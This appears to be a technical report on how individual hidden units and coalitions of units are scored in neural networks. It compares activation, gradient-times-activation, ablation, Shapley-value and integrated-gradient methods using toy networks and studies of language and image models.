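# Hidden-unit coalitions and misleading single-unit attribution in neural networks

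## What a hidden unit contributes and how it is scored

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B for internal units that matter together. They found six that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six distorts most of the model's predictions at that point, but removing any one does almost no damage, so a researcher who removed units one at a time would probably have missed all six.

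A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or a coded form of words, and produces an answer as output. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units, or neurons. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. No one specifies what each unit should do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

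The activation then travels onward over the unit's own connections, each of which has an outgoing weight. In the simplest case, a linear readout, the output y just adds up what arrives:

y = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight and b is a constant. The product wᵢaᵢ is the unit's contribution to y. Suppose unit A has an outgoing weight of 40 and unit B has an outgoing weight of 0.01. Between two inputs, A's activation rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and B's rises from 2 to 7. A then changes the output by 40 × 0.05 = 2 and B changes it by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so B has one fortieth of A's effect even though its activation changed 100 times as much.

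Today's language models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one word position to another, and MLP blocks process each position separately. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) follow the usual convention and treat each coordinate of the activation vector just before an MLP block's final matrix as a neuron. A neuron's outgoing weights are then a whole column of that matrix. The block adds its result to the residual stream, a running sum that every later component takes as input. Later layers therefore transform a neuron's contribution before it reaches the output, so the product wᵢaᵢ measures only the neuron's direct influence.

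### Contribution analysis and relevance

Multiplying activation by outgoing weight goes back to Sanger's contribution analysis of 1989. As Shultz and Elman recount in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Sanger reasoned that a hidden unit has little effect on an output if either its activation or its outgoing weight is small, even if the other is large. Sanger also multiplied by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive contribution always pushed the output toward the correct answer. Sanger tested the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to convert written English into speech. Sanger built a three-way table of contributions (output unit by hidden unit by input), cut slices from it and ran a principal components analysis on each slice to find the few directions along which many contributions vary together. Contribution analysis therefore began more as a search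 for patterns across units than as a ranking of them.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks whose connections skip layers, where a table of hidden units alone misses much of the traffic. Their formula for the contribution of sending unit j to output k on input i is

cᵢⱼₖ = wⱼₖ · aᵢⱼ · 2tₖᵢ

where the target t is +0.5 or −0.5, so that the last factor supplies only a sign. On a continuous version of the XOR problem (answer "yes" when exactly one of two numbers is high) they trained three networks and found that the hidden units shared the work of sorting the inputs, with no clean division of labour. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, later dropped the sign, on the ground that a network has no access to the correct answer while it computes its own. They also stopped standardising the contributions, a step that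 had erased the differences between weights. With the weights back in, two components separated most points of two interlocking spirals, which the earlier analyses of the same problem had failed to do. Contribution in the plain sense of activation times weight dates from this line of work, and Melander (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, takes up contributions again for newer networks.

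A network can be built so that no single contribution matters much. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria described a reading network from the 1990s with 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needed. Bullinaria added the extra units to model brain damage, which required that losing any one unit have very little effect. The chapter measures this robustness with a ratio C, one contribution divided by the total of all contributions. If C exceeds 1, removing that contribution flips the sign of the total and usually changes the answer. In a simpler model, the share of inputs that depended on at least one such contribution fell from 100% in the smallest networks to zero in networks with more than 150 hidden units. Twenty contributions with C = 0.05 each make up the whole total, even though removing any one of them has a negligible effect.

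Mozer and Smolensky took a different route in the late 1980s. Open up a trained network, they complained, and all you see is "a big pile of goo". Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units they could cut away, and they distrusted outgoing weights as a guide. The effects of several large weights may cancel, the receiving units may already be saturated, or the unit may be so nearly constant that a fixed number could replace it. They defined the relevance of unit i by what happens to the network's error E on the training data:

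ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Computing ρᵢ exactly takes a full pass through the data for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore estimated it by introducing a coefficient αᵢ that multiplies each unit's activation aᵢ. The coefficient is 1 when the network runs normally and 0 when the unit is removed. Their estimate of ρᵢ is −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1, which by the chain rule equals −aᵢ · ∂E/∂aᵢ.

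One test of the measure used a network with one hidden unit for a general rule, covering fifteen cases, and another for a single exception. Over 100 training runs, the rule unit averaged 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17 when the output was absolute error. With squared error, the order reversed because the slope of squared error approaches zero as the network's output nears its target. The rule unit then averaged 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The ranking of units in the same network therefore depended on which quantity was chosen as the output.

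To trim a network, Mozer and Smolensky trained it, deleted the least relevant unit and repeated these steps. They were surprised that performance often stayed above their criterion after they removed a hidden unit, even without retraining. They concluded that the network was not spreading its solution over all its units. That may be true, but performance would also stay above the criterion if several units could each do the same job, and removing single units does not distinguish the two cases.

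### Three families of single-unit score

Single-unit attribution gives each unit its own importance score. The score that takes the least compute is the size of the unit's activation on input x, |aᵢ(x)|, or the change in activation from a reference input x′, aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′). The change can also be measured between two versions of a model on the same input. Neither score reflects anything that happens after the unit, including whether the unit raises or lowers the output.

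A better-informed score multiplies the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly:

aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

In a linear readout the gradient is wᵢ, so the score equals the unit's contribution. In deeper networks the gradient stands in for the outgoing weight and everything downstream of it. Shilov and colleagues use the absolute value of this score and take y to be the log-probability of the model's most probable next word-piece. One backward pass is enough to score every unit.

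The weakness of this score is that the gradient describes the output only near the current activation. Two toy cases adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) show that the score can be too low or too high. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and 1, and a = 2. The gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although setting a to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Now suppose the output is a − 1 when a exceeds 1 and zero otherwise, and a = 1.01. The gradient is 1 and the score is 1.01, but the output is only 0.01.

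Integrated gradients was first devised to score inputs such as pixels. It moves the input in small steps from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value, and accumulates the gradients along the way. The scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input.

The third family measures an effect directly. Ablate the unit, which means replace its activation with some other value r, run the network again and take the difference:

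Δᵢ = y(x) − y(x, with aᵢ replaced by r)

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well scores that take little compute match the drop in output when part of a network is removed. Using 100 photographs and an image classifier called Inception, they removed high-scoring filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at every place in the image, one at a time. The correlation between score and drop in output was 0.07 for activation size and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They warn that removing filters singly is much like computing a coarse gradient, so the comparison favours gradient times activation from the start. The result supports using gradient times activation as a shortcut to single ablation, but it doesn't establish whether single ablation is the right test.

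### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation comes in several forms, according to the replacement value r. Zero ablation sets r to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, μᵢ. Resampling ablation uses the activation aᵢ′ that the unit has on some other input. For a linear readout the three effects are easy to write down:

- zero ablation: wᵢaᵢ
- mean ablation: wᵢ(aᵢ − μᵢ)
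- resampling ablation: wᵢ(aᵢ − aᵢ′)

A unit with a constant activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 2 scores 10 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation across inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) lean against zero ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning and values taken from a real input tend to keep the network closer to its normal working range.

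An ablation score can also depend on how the replacement value is chosen. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each position in the text, over 20,000 samples, but notes that the last position of the longest prompt has only one sample, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own value. For resampling, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) draws replacement activations from quite different kinds of input: random characters, random tokens and text that another model wrote. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons, so an ablation score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

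Activation patching generalises resampling. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts share their grammar and differ in the landmark, so the patch tests only what depends on the landmark. The saved activations can also come from running another version of the model on the same prompt.

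The direction of the patch matters because copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows what breaks the behaviour, while copying them from a normal run into an altered one shows what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that responds if A or B is active. Disabling only one changes nothing, since the other still works. If both are disabled, restoring either one brings the response back. If the component instead needs both A and B, disabling either one stops the response, and when both are disabled, restoring only one does not bring it back.

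### From single units to coalitions

A set of units is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when the other tested units are removed, or if patching it brings about a given change. In the "A or B" case, each unit is sufficient, and the pair is necessary although neither unit is necessary by itself.

Shilov and colleagues test for necessity and sufficiency with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. They count a set of neurons as necessary on a prompt if removing it shifts the model's next-word distribution by at least 0.7. They count it as sufficient if the distribution shifts by at most 0.2 when they keep the set and a few neurons that score highly on prompts of all kinds, and remove every other MLP neuron in the same layers. They also check that removing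 the set along with those other neurons does damage, because otherwise the small shift would not show that the set matters. Removing enough of any network will break it, so Li and Subramani test necessity by comparing each removal with that of a random set of the same size and mix of components.

Joint ablation means ablating several units in the same run. If Δ(S) is the effect of ablating all the units in a set S together, additivity is the case in which

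Δ(S) = the sum of Δᵢ over the units i in S

A linear readout is exactly additive, since removing units 1 and 2 under zero ablation lowers y by w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. Additivity can fail when a later step is nonlinear, whether that step is a yes-or-no decision, a saturated unit or another layer. In the "A or B" case, each single effect is 0 but the joint effect is 1, so the single effects add up to less than the joint effect. When the component needs both, each single effect is 1 and the joint effect is still 1, so they add up to more.

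In this report, a coalition is a set of units whose joint effect on an output cannot be determined by testing each unit separately. The term describes how the output responds to single and joint interventions, and implies no intention or agreement among the units.

One source of coalitions is redundancy, the ability of some units to supply an effect when others are missing. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a language model in which single units have readable roles. Ablating the output of a unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of information based on natural logarithms). The paper attributes this to redundancy rather than irrelevance, because training had spread the same feature over many units, and it recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.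 Another source is self-repair, in which the remaining components change their behaviour after an ablation and partly restore what was lost. Both make a unit's individual score smaller than its role in the intact network would suggest.

Researchers cannot test every combination of units because there are too many. The six layers that hold the "an" neurons contain 86,016 MLP neurons, which form about 3.7 billion pairs and even more groups of three. Researchers have to either guess which groups are likely to matter and test those, or sample combinations and average the results. They use sampling to estimate Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all the orders in which the units could be added.

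## A small worked network in which single-unit tests fail

Errors in single-unit scores are hard to detect in a real language model because nobody knows beforehand what each unit does. In a constructed network the output formula is known, so a reader can work out each unit's role by hand and compare it with the scores.

### A sum of 45 contributions

In this example, a linear readout has 45 hidden units, and further training has raised the activation of every unit on one input. The output y has risen by 4.4, and a researcher wants to know which units are responsible. Each unit's share of the rise is its change in activation times its outgoing weight. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same rule for linear layers in DeepLIFT, which scores units by how far their activations are from chosen reference values.

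| Units | Change in activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution of each | Contribution of all | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 conspicuous unit | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 4 heavily weighted units | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 45.5% |
| 40 lightly weighted units | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 45.5% |
| All 45 units | | | | 4.40 | 100% |

Ranking the units by change in activation puts the conspicuous unit first because its activation changed 16 times as much as any other unit's, but it accounts for only 9% of the rise. The other 44 units tie for second, so the ranking doesn't separate the four that contribute 0.5 each from the forty that contribute 0.05 each. This gap between activity and effect also appears outside toy cases. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) perturbed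 many sites in artificial neural networks and found that, because of later processing, a unit's activity may not reflect its causal effect.

Ranking by contribution is better because it puts the four heavily weighted units first and moves the conspicuous unit down to fifth. If the researcher restores the old activation of every unit that contributes 0.4 or more, the rise of 4.4 shrinks by 2.4, or 55%. The remaining 2.0 comes from forty units that each contribute about 1% of the rise, so they all fall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would include them, and in this toy network it would include nothing irrelevant. But in a large network, thousands of units may change slightly for unrelated reasons, and a threshold that low would include many of them too. Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel, which makes it harder to choose a threshold.

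The forty units are not a coalition for y, because their single effects add up to exactly their joint effect. A researcher who adds up the small scores instead of discarding them gets the right total. This changes if y feeds into a decision. Suppose the network answers "yes" only when the rise exceeds 3. Removing any one unit's contribution leaves a rise of at least 3.9, so the answer stays "yes" and all 45 units score zero. Removing the contributions of all four heavily weighted units leaves 2.4, as does removing those of the forty, so the answer becomes "no" in both cases. Adding up the single-unit scores would not predict either change.

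### Three substitutes

Now let three hidden units feed an output that saturates at 1:

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

All three activations equal 1, and removing a unit means setting its activation to zero.

| Units removed | Sum of remaining activations | Output y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The units together produce the whole output, yet single ablation gives each of them a score of zero. The sum is 3, well past the point where the output stops rising, so a small change in any activation has no effect, and gradient times activation is also zero.

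Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this failure with two inputs instead of three. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that an input should receive some credit if changing it changes the output, and uses a single saturated input, like the one in the earlier toy case, to show that plain gradients can violate this requirement. Ablation meets the requirement when there is only one input, but fails when a second input can produce the same output.

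With two substitutes, a researcher could find them by removing units in pairs. With three, pairs fail as well. A common way to look for interactions, which *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also uses, is to subtract the two single effects from the joint effect:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

For any pair of the three substitutes this is 0 − 0 − 0 = 0. Someone who tested the removal of each unit and each pair would conclude that h₁, h₂ and h₃ do nothing, separately or together. In general, detecting k complete substitutes requires removing all k at once. The six layers that hold the "an" neurons contain about 106 trillion groups of three neurons. Exhaustive testing is feasible for short lists of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* covers all 4,096 subsets of twelve preselected neurons.

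Removing units one after another, without putting them back, gives a different wrong answer. Performance is unchanged after the first two removals and collapses after the third, so the test attributes the whole effect to whichever unit is removed last. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same problem in automated searches that go through a model's connections one by one and discard those that seem not to matter. The search usually keeps one member of a set of substitutes, and which one depends on the search order.

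### Three units that depend on one another

A small change to the formula reverses the pattern:

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2)

Again all three activations equal 1 and the output is 1.

| Units removed | Sum of remaining activations | Output y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Single ablation now identifies every member of the group, but it overstates what each one contributes. The three scores add up to 3, although the output was 1. Gradient times activation overstates the contributions in the same way, because the slope is 1 for each unit. The output needs h₁, but saying that h₁ accounts for 100% of it would wrongly imply that the other two units contribute nothing.

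This kind of dependence can arise when one step builds on another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Corrupting either the head's output or the representation of "Peace" stops the neuron from promoting "Prize".

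As in the earlier "A or B" example, we can distinguish the two networks by restoring units instead of removing them. Starting with all three activations at zero, restoring any one unit recovers the output if the units are substitutes, but all three must be restored if they depend on each other.

Chen and colleagues use this contrast to sort the connections in a language model. They distinguish ADDER gates, which sum their inputs like the linear readout, from OR gates (substitutes) and AND gates (mutual dependence). They search for important connections twice, once by removal and once by restoration. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the removal search finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoration search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. The sorting can go wrong if one search keeps more connections than the other. For example, a surplus in the removal search makes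 additive connections look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number of connections in each search.

They checked the result on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. Removing one connection had little effect for OR gates, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because connections were placed in the OR group when the removal search did not find them. Comparing the gates with an earlier analysis of the same task gives better evidence, since OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while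 AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, v(S) is the output when only the units in S are active. In both three-unit networks, v is 0 when no unit is active and 1 when all three are. A unit's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders of adding the units in which that unit raises the output from 0 to 1.

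| Order of adding | Unit that raises y: substitutes | Unit that raises y: mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₁ | h₃ |
| h₁, h₃, h₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
| h₂, h₁, h₃ | h₂ | h₃ |
| h₂, h₃, h₁ | h₂ | h₁ |
| h₃, h₁, h₂ | h₃ | h₂ |
| h₃, h₂, h₁ | h₃ | h₁ |

All the credit goes to the first unit in the order when the units are substitutes, and to the last when they are mutually dependent. Each unit comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so every unit receives 2/6 = 1/3 in both networks.

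The general formula for n units gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain unit i. With three units, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets that hold one other unit, and 1/3 when S holds both. Adding unit i matters only when S is empty for the substitutes, and only when S already holds the other two units for the dependent units. In both cases the sum has only one nonzero term, and its weight is 1/3.

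Integrated gradients reach the same score by another route. In the notation of Sundararajan and colleagues, the score of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x′ is the baseline and F the output. Let the three hidden activations play the part of the inputs and take zero as the baseline. Halfway along the path, at α = 0.5, each activation is 0.5, and in general each equals α. The output of the substitutes is then min(1, 3α), which rises until α = 1/3 and is flat afterwards. The gradient for each unit is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, and the integral is 1/3. The output of the dependent units is max(0, 3α − 2), which is flat until α = 2/3. The gradient is 1 only over the last third of the path, so the integral is again 1/3.

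Any method that meets two conditions set by Sundararajan and colleagues would give the same scores here. The conditions are completeness (the scores add up to the total change in output) and symmetry (units with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores). Three interchangeable units that share an output of 1 must then get 1/3 each, whatever function connects them to the output. Both methods improve on single ablation, which gave a total of 0 in one network and 3 in the other, because they find the group and divide the credit sensibly. But a researcher who sees three scores of 1/3 cannot tell whether the network would keep its output if one unit were removed, and in one of these networks it would not.

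For Shapley values there is a deeper reason for the tie. Any game has a dual, defined by

w(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S)

where N is the set of all units and N \ S is what remains after taking S away. In a neural network this is the joint ablation effect Δ(S). *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values, so it makes no difference to the scores whether a researcher measures what units achieve when added or what the network loses when they go. The two toy networks are each other's duals. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, proves this for groups of any size, with committees in place of networks. If any one member can pass a proposal, blocking it takes all of them, and if passing it takes all of them, any one can block it. The Shapley value for voting treats the power to pass and the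 power to block alike.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, give another way to derive the tie. They show that a model's output can be broken into AND effects and OR effects, and that the Shapley value splits each effect evenly among its members, whichever type it is. They also show that scores depend on how the units are grouped. If a researcher treats h₁ and h₂ as a single block, there are two players instead of three, and the block and h₃ get 1/2 each. The score of h₃ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the network has not changed, and the block gets less than the 2/3 that h₁ and h₂ received in total as separate units.

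A score for pairs can break the tie. *Shapley interaction indices* compare the effect of adding two units together with the effects of adding them separately, and average the result over the sets of other units that might already be present. The quantity to average, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it, is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

With three units, S is either empty or holds the one remaining unit, and each case has weight 1/2. For the substitutes, the two values are −1 and 0, so every pair scores −1/2. For the dependent units, they are 0 and 1, so every pair scores +1/2. The pairwise ablation test missed the substitutes because it only removed units from the full network, while this index also covers cases in which most of the network is absent. The index therefore needs more runs, and in a large network researchers can only estimate it from samples, as they do ordinary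 Shapley values.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because the three activations are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ, in which the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 1/2 because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but the Shapley answer is safer for someone looking for coalitions, because a score of zero for x₂ hides that the output depends on it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* cautions, however, that a Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes, not what it computes.

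### Two opposite uses of "redundancy"

Studies of joint ablation use "redundancy" for opposite results. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, uses it when joint damage exceeds what single ablations predict. In small transformers trained to sort numbers, removing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses the term when joint effects are smaller than the sum of the single effects. That study ablated features, which are patterns of activation spread over many units, in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two related features together had about 0.74 times the sum of their single effects, and removing three had about 0.59 times the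 sum. Kendiukhov reserves "synergy" for joint effects above the sum, which Ye calls redundancy.

The confusion comes from the difference between adding and removing units. Adding substitutes to an empty network has a smaller joint effect than the sum of their individual effects (1 against 3 in the toy example). Removing them from a full network has a larger joint effect than the sum (1 against 0). Mutually dependent units show the opposite pattern in both cases. A joint effect below the sum is therefore a good sign of substitutes only in experiments that add units.

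A logical gate that needs several features at once produces ablation effects below the sum of the single effects, as the dependent units did with a joint effect of 1 and single effects adding up to 3. Kendiukhov infers that the model contains no such gates because only 7 of about 5,000 measured effects of removing three features exceeded the sum of the single effects. But this result is compatible with such gates. For the features tested, it is evidence against complete substitutes, whose joint removal would do more damage than the single removals suggest.

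From here on, "redundancy" means only the ability of some units to supply an effect when others are missing, as it did at the start. In ablation experiments, its usual sign is a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, but this does not prove that the units carry the same information. In the 45-unit network with a yes-or-no answer, the four heavily weighted units also had single effects of zero and a joint effect of 1. The total was far enough above 3 that removing any one of them did not change the answer, even though the others did not make up for the loss.

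### Pairs of units in a digit classifier

Researchers used pairwise ablation to look for redundancy well before the recent work on language models. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters damage part of the brain and see which abilities suffer. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. They then disabled units in the first hidden layer by setting all their incoming weights to zero.

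When units were disabled one at a time, accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points for unit 12, 11.6 for unit 19 and only 1.4 for unit 6. Meyes and colleagues name unit 6 and three others with similarly small effects as the best candidates for pruning. The toy networks show that this inference can fail, since three units that can substitute for one another would also look dispensable when tested one by one. Here, though, the incoming weights of the four units had hardly changed during training, which is separate evidence that they were idle.

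Next they disabled units in pairs and looked for pairs that caused more damage together than the sum of the damage from disabling each unit alone, which they took as the mark of redundancy. Units 4 and 16 exceeded that sum by the most, but units 12 and 19 showed the redundancy most clearly. The network classified more than half of the sixes in the test set correctly with either unit disabled alone, but wrongly with both disabled. For each of those images, a researcher testing one unit at a time would have concluded that neither unit mattered.

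Joint ablation could also raise accuracy on a digit by more than the sum of the single-unit effects. Disabling unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and disabling unit 10 raised it by 0.45, for a sum of 3.59. Disabling both raised it by 5.16 points but sharply reduced accuracy on other digits.

The experiment gives limited evidence of how common such pairs are, because Meyes and colleagues present detailed results for only three of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty units, all from a single trained network. The results can also be explained without assuming, as they do, that the two units in a pair represent the same features of a digit. A classifier picks the digit with the highest score, so it classifies an image of a six correctly as long as "6" scores highest by any margin. Two units that detect quite different strokes could each reduce that margin without eliminating it,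 but eliminate it together. Measuring the margin instead of counting correct answers would help to separate the two explanations. If disabling both units reduces the margin by just the sum of the two single reductions, the extra errors come from the cut-off between right and wrong answers, and we need not suppose that either unit was compensating for the other.

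## An image classifier: ranking channels by contribution

The first hidden layer of the digit classifier had only 20 units. Photograph classifiers have hundreds or thousands of channels per layer, so researchers need a score to help them choose which groups to remove. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces across all positions in an image, so removing it switches off one pattern detector everywhere.

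### Groups built from single-channel scores

One option is to start by removing channels one at a time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A channel can therefore score near zero because its effect is averaged over hundreds of classes, even if it isn't redundant.

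They then removed channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random channels made almost no difference. This kind of search could still miss the three substitutes from the toy network, because removing just one of them changes nothing.

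Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of another place classifier, VGG-16, by how much removing each one alone damaged performance. They ranked the channels on training images and tested groups of them on new images. For the class "ski resort", the classifier had to tell ski resorts from all other places, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

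| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 highest-ranked | 64.0% |
| 20 highest-ranked | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 highest-ranked | 77.7% |

Single-channel scores worked well here. The top 20 channels were necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and the pattern was similar across all 365 classes. The table also gives some evidence against hidden substitutes. Removing the other 492 channels together did no serious damage, which suggests that the network did not rely on a group of channels that each scored zero alone. Accuracy fell when the top 20 were removed, which suggests that the other 492 did not contain a complete backup for them.

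### How CODEC finds patterns of contribution

Melander and four colleagues at Stanford University start from what channels contribute instead of what happens when they are removed. They use a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition) to look for channels that tend to contribute together. They applied it to ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset.

For each image they take the output y to be the top logit, which is the raw score of the class that the network favours. Scoring every hidden unit against all 1,000 classes would have produced a three-way table too large to analyse. They then apply integrated gradients to the hidden units, with ten steps between the baseline image and the actual one. The contribution of hidden unit j is approximately

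Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂y/∂hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k − 1)

where hⱼ is the unit's activation and k runs from 1 to 10. Ten steps give only an approximation. In the toy networks of three units, this formula would give each substitute 0.3 and each mutually dependent unit 0.4 instead of 1/3.

Adding up a channel's contributions at all positions in the image gives one number for that channel. Melander's group computed these numbers for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, which took about four hours on one graphics processor.

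The last step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers by adding together a few patterns from a large stock. If c is the list of channel contributions on one image, the autoencoder approximates it as

c ≈ z₁m₁ + z₂m₂ + z₃m₃ + …

Each m is a fixed pattern of weights over the channels, which the paper calls a mode. Each z is a loading, the strength of that mode on the image, and the autoencoder sets any loading below a threshold to zero. There were three times as many modes as channels. The autoencoder's reconstructions captured 85% of the variance in contributions on average, and a matching autoencoder for activations captured 84%.

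Melander's group used only positive contributions to find the modes, so a channel that mostly lowers the favoured score cannot appear in a mode, even if removing it would change the network's answer.

### What contributions show that activations do not

Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and they became sparser with depth. The paper measures this with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all n channels have the same value and 1 when only one channel is active:

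(√n − sum of absolute values / square root of the sum of squares) / (√n − 1)

The mathematics does not guarantee this result. In the 45-unit network from the previous section, contributions have an index of 0.49, lower than the 0.57 for changes in activation. The greater sparsity of contributions is therefore a finding about ResNet-50. Melander's group concludes that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision, but the index alone cannot establish that, because it can be high even when many channels make small contributions, as forty units do in the toy network.

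Contributions can be positive or negative, depending on whether a channel raises or lowers the favoured score. ResNet-50's hidden activations don't show this difference because they pass through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A strongly active channel can therefore still lower the score. In early layers, channels that pushed the score up strongly at some positions in the image also tended to push it down strongly at others. In later layers, the two effects became less correlated, and the contributions of individual channels moved towards a single sign.

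The paper suggests that early channels detect edges and textures, which are strongly correlated across an image, and that contributions of both signs help remove this correlation. Whatever the reason, the mix of signs affects how early channels rank. A channel that adds 5.0 in one place and subtracts 4.8 in another has a net contribution of 0.2, so a ranking by net contribution would put it near the bottom.

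### Removing and keeping the selected channels

Melander's group connected modes with classes by correlating each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with a list marking which images belong to a class. Modes built from contributions matched classes better than modes built from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the contributions already depend on the network's prediction, even though the autoencoder is not given the class labels. When the network predicts "panda", every contribution includes a gradient of the panda score, even in an early layer whose activations barely distinguish pandas from other animals. The removal tests are better evidence because they measure changes in the network's predictions.

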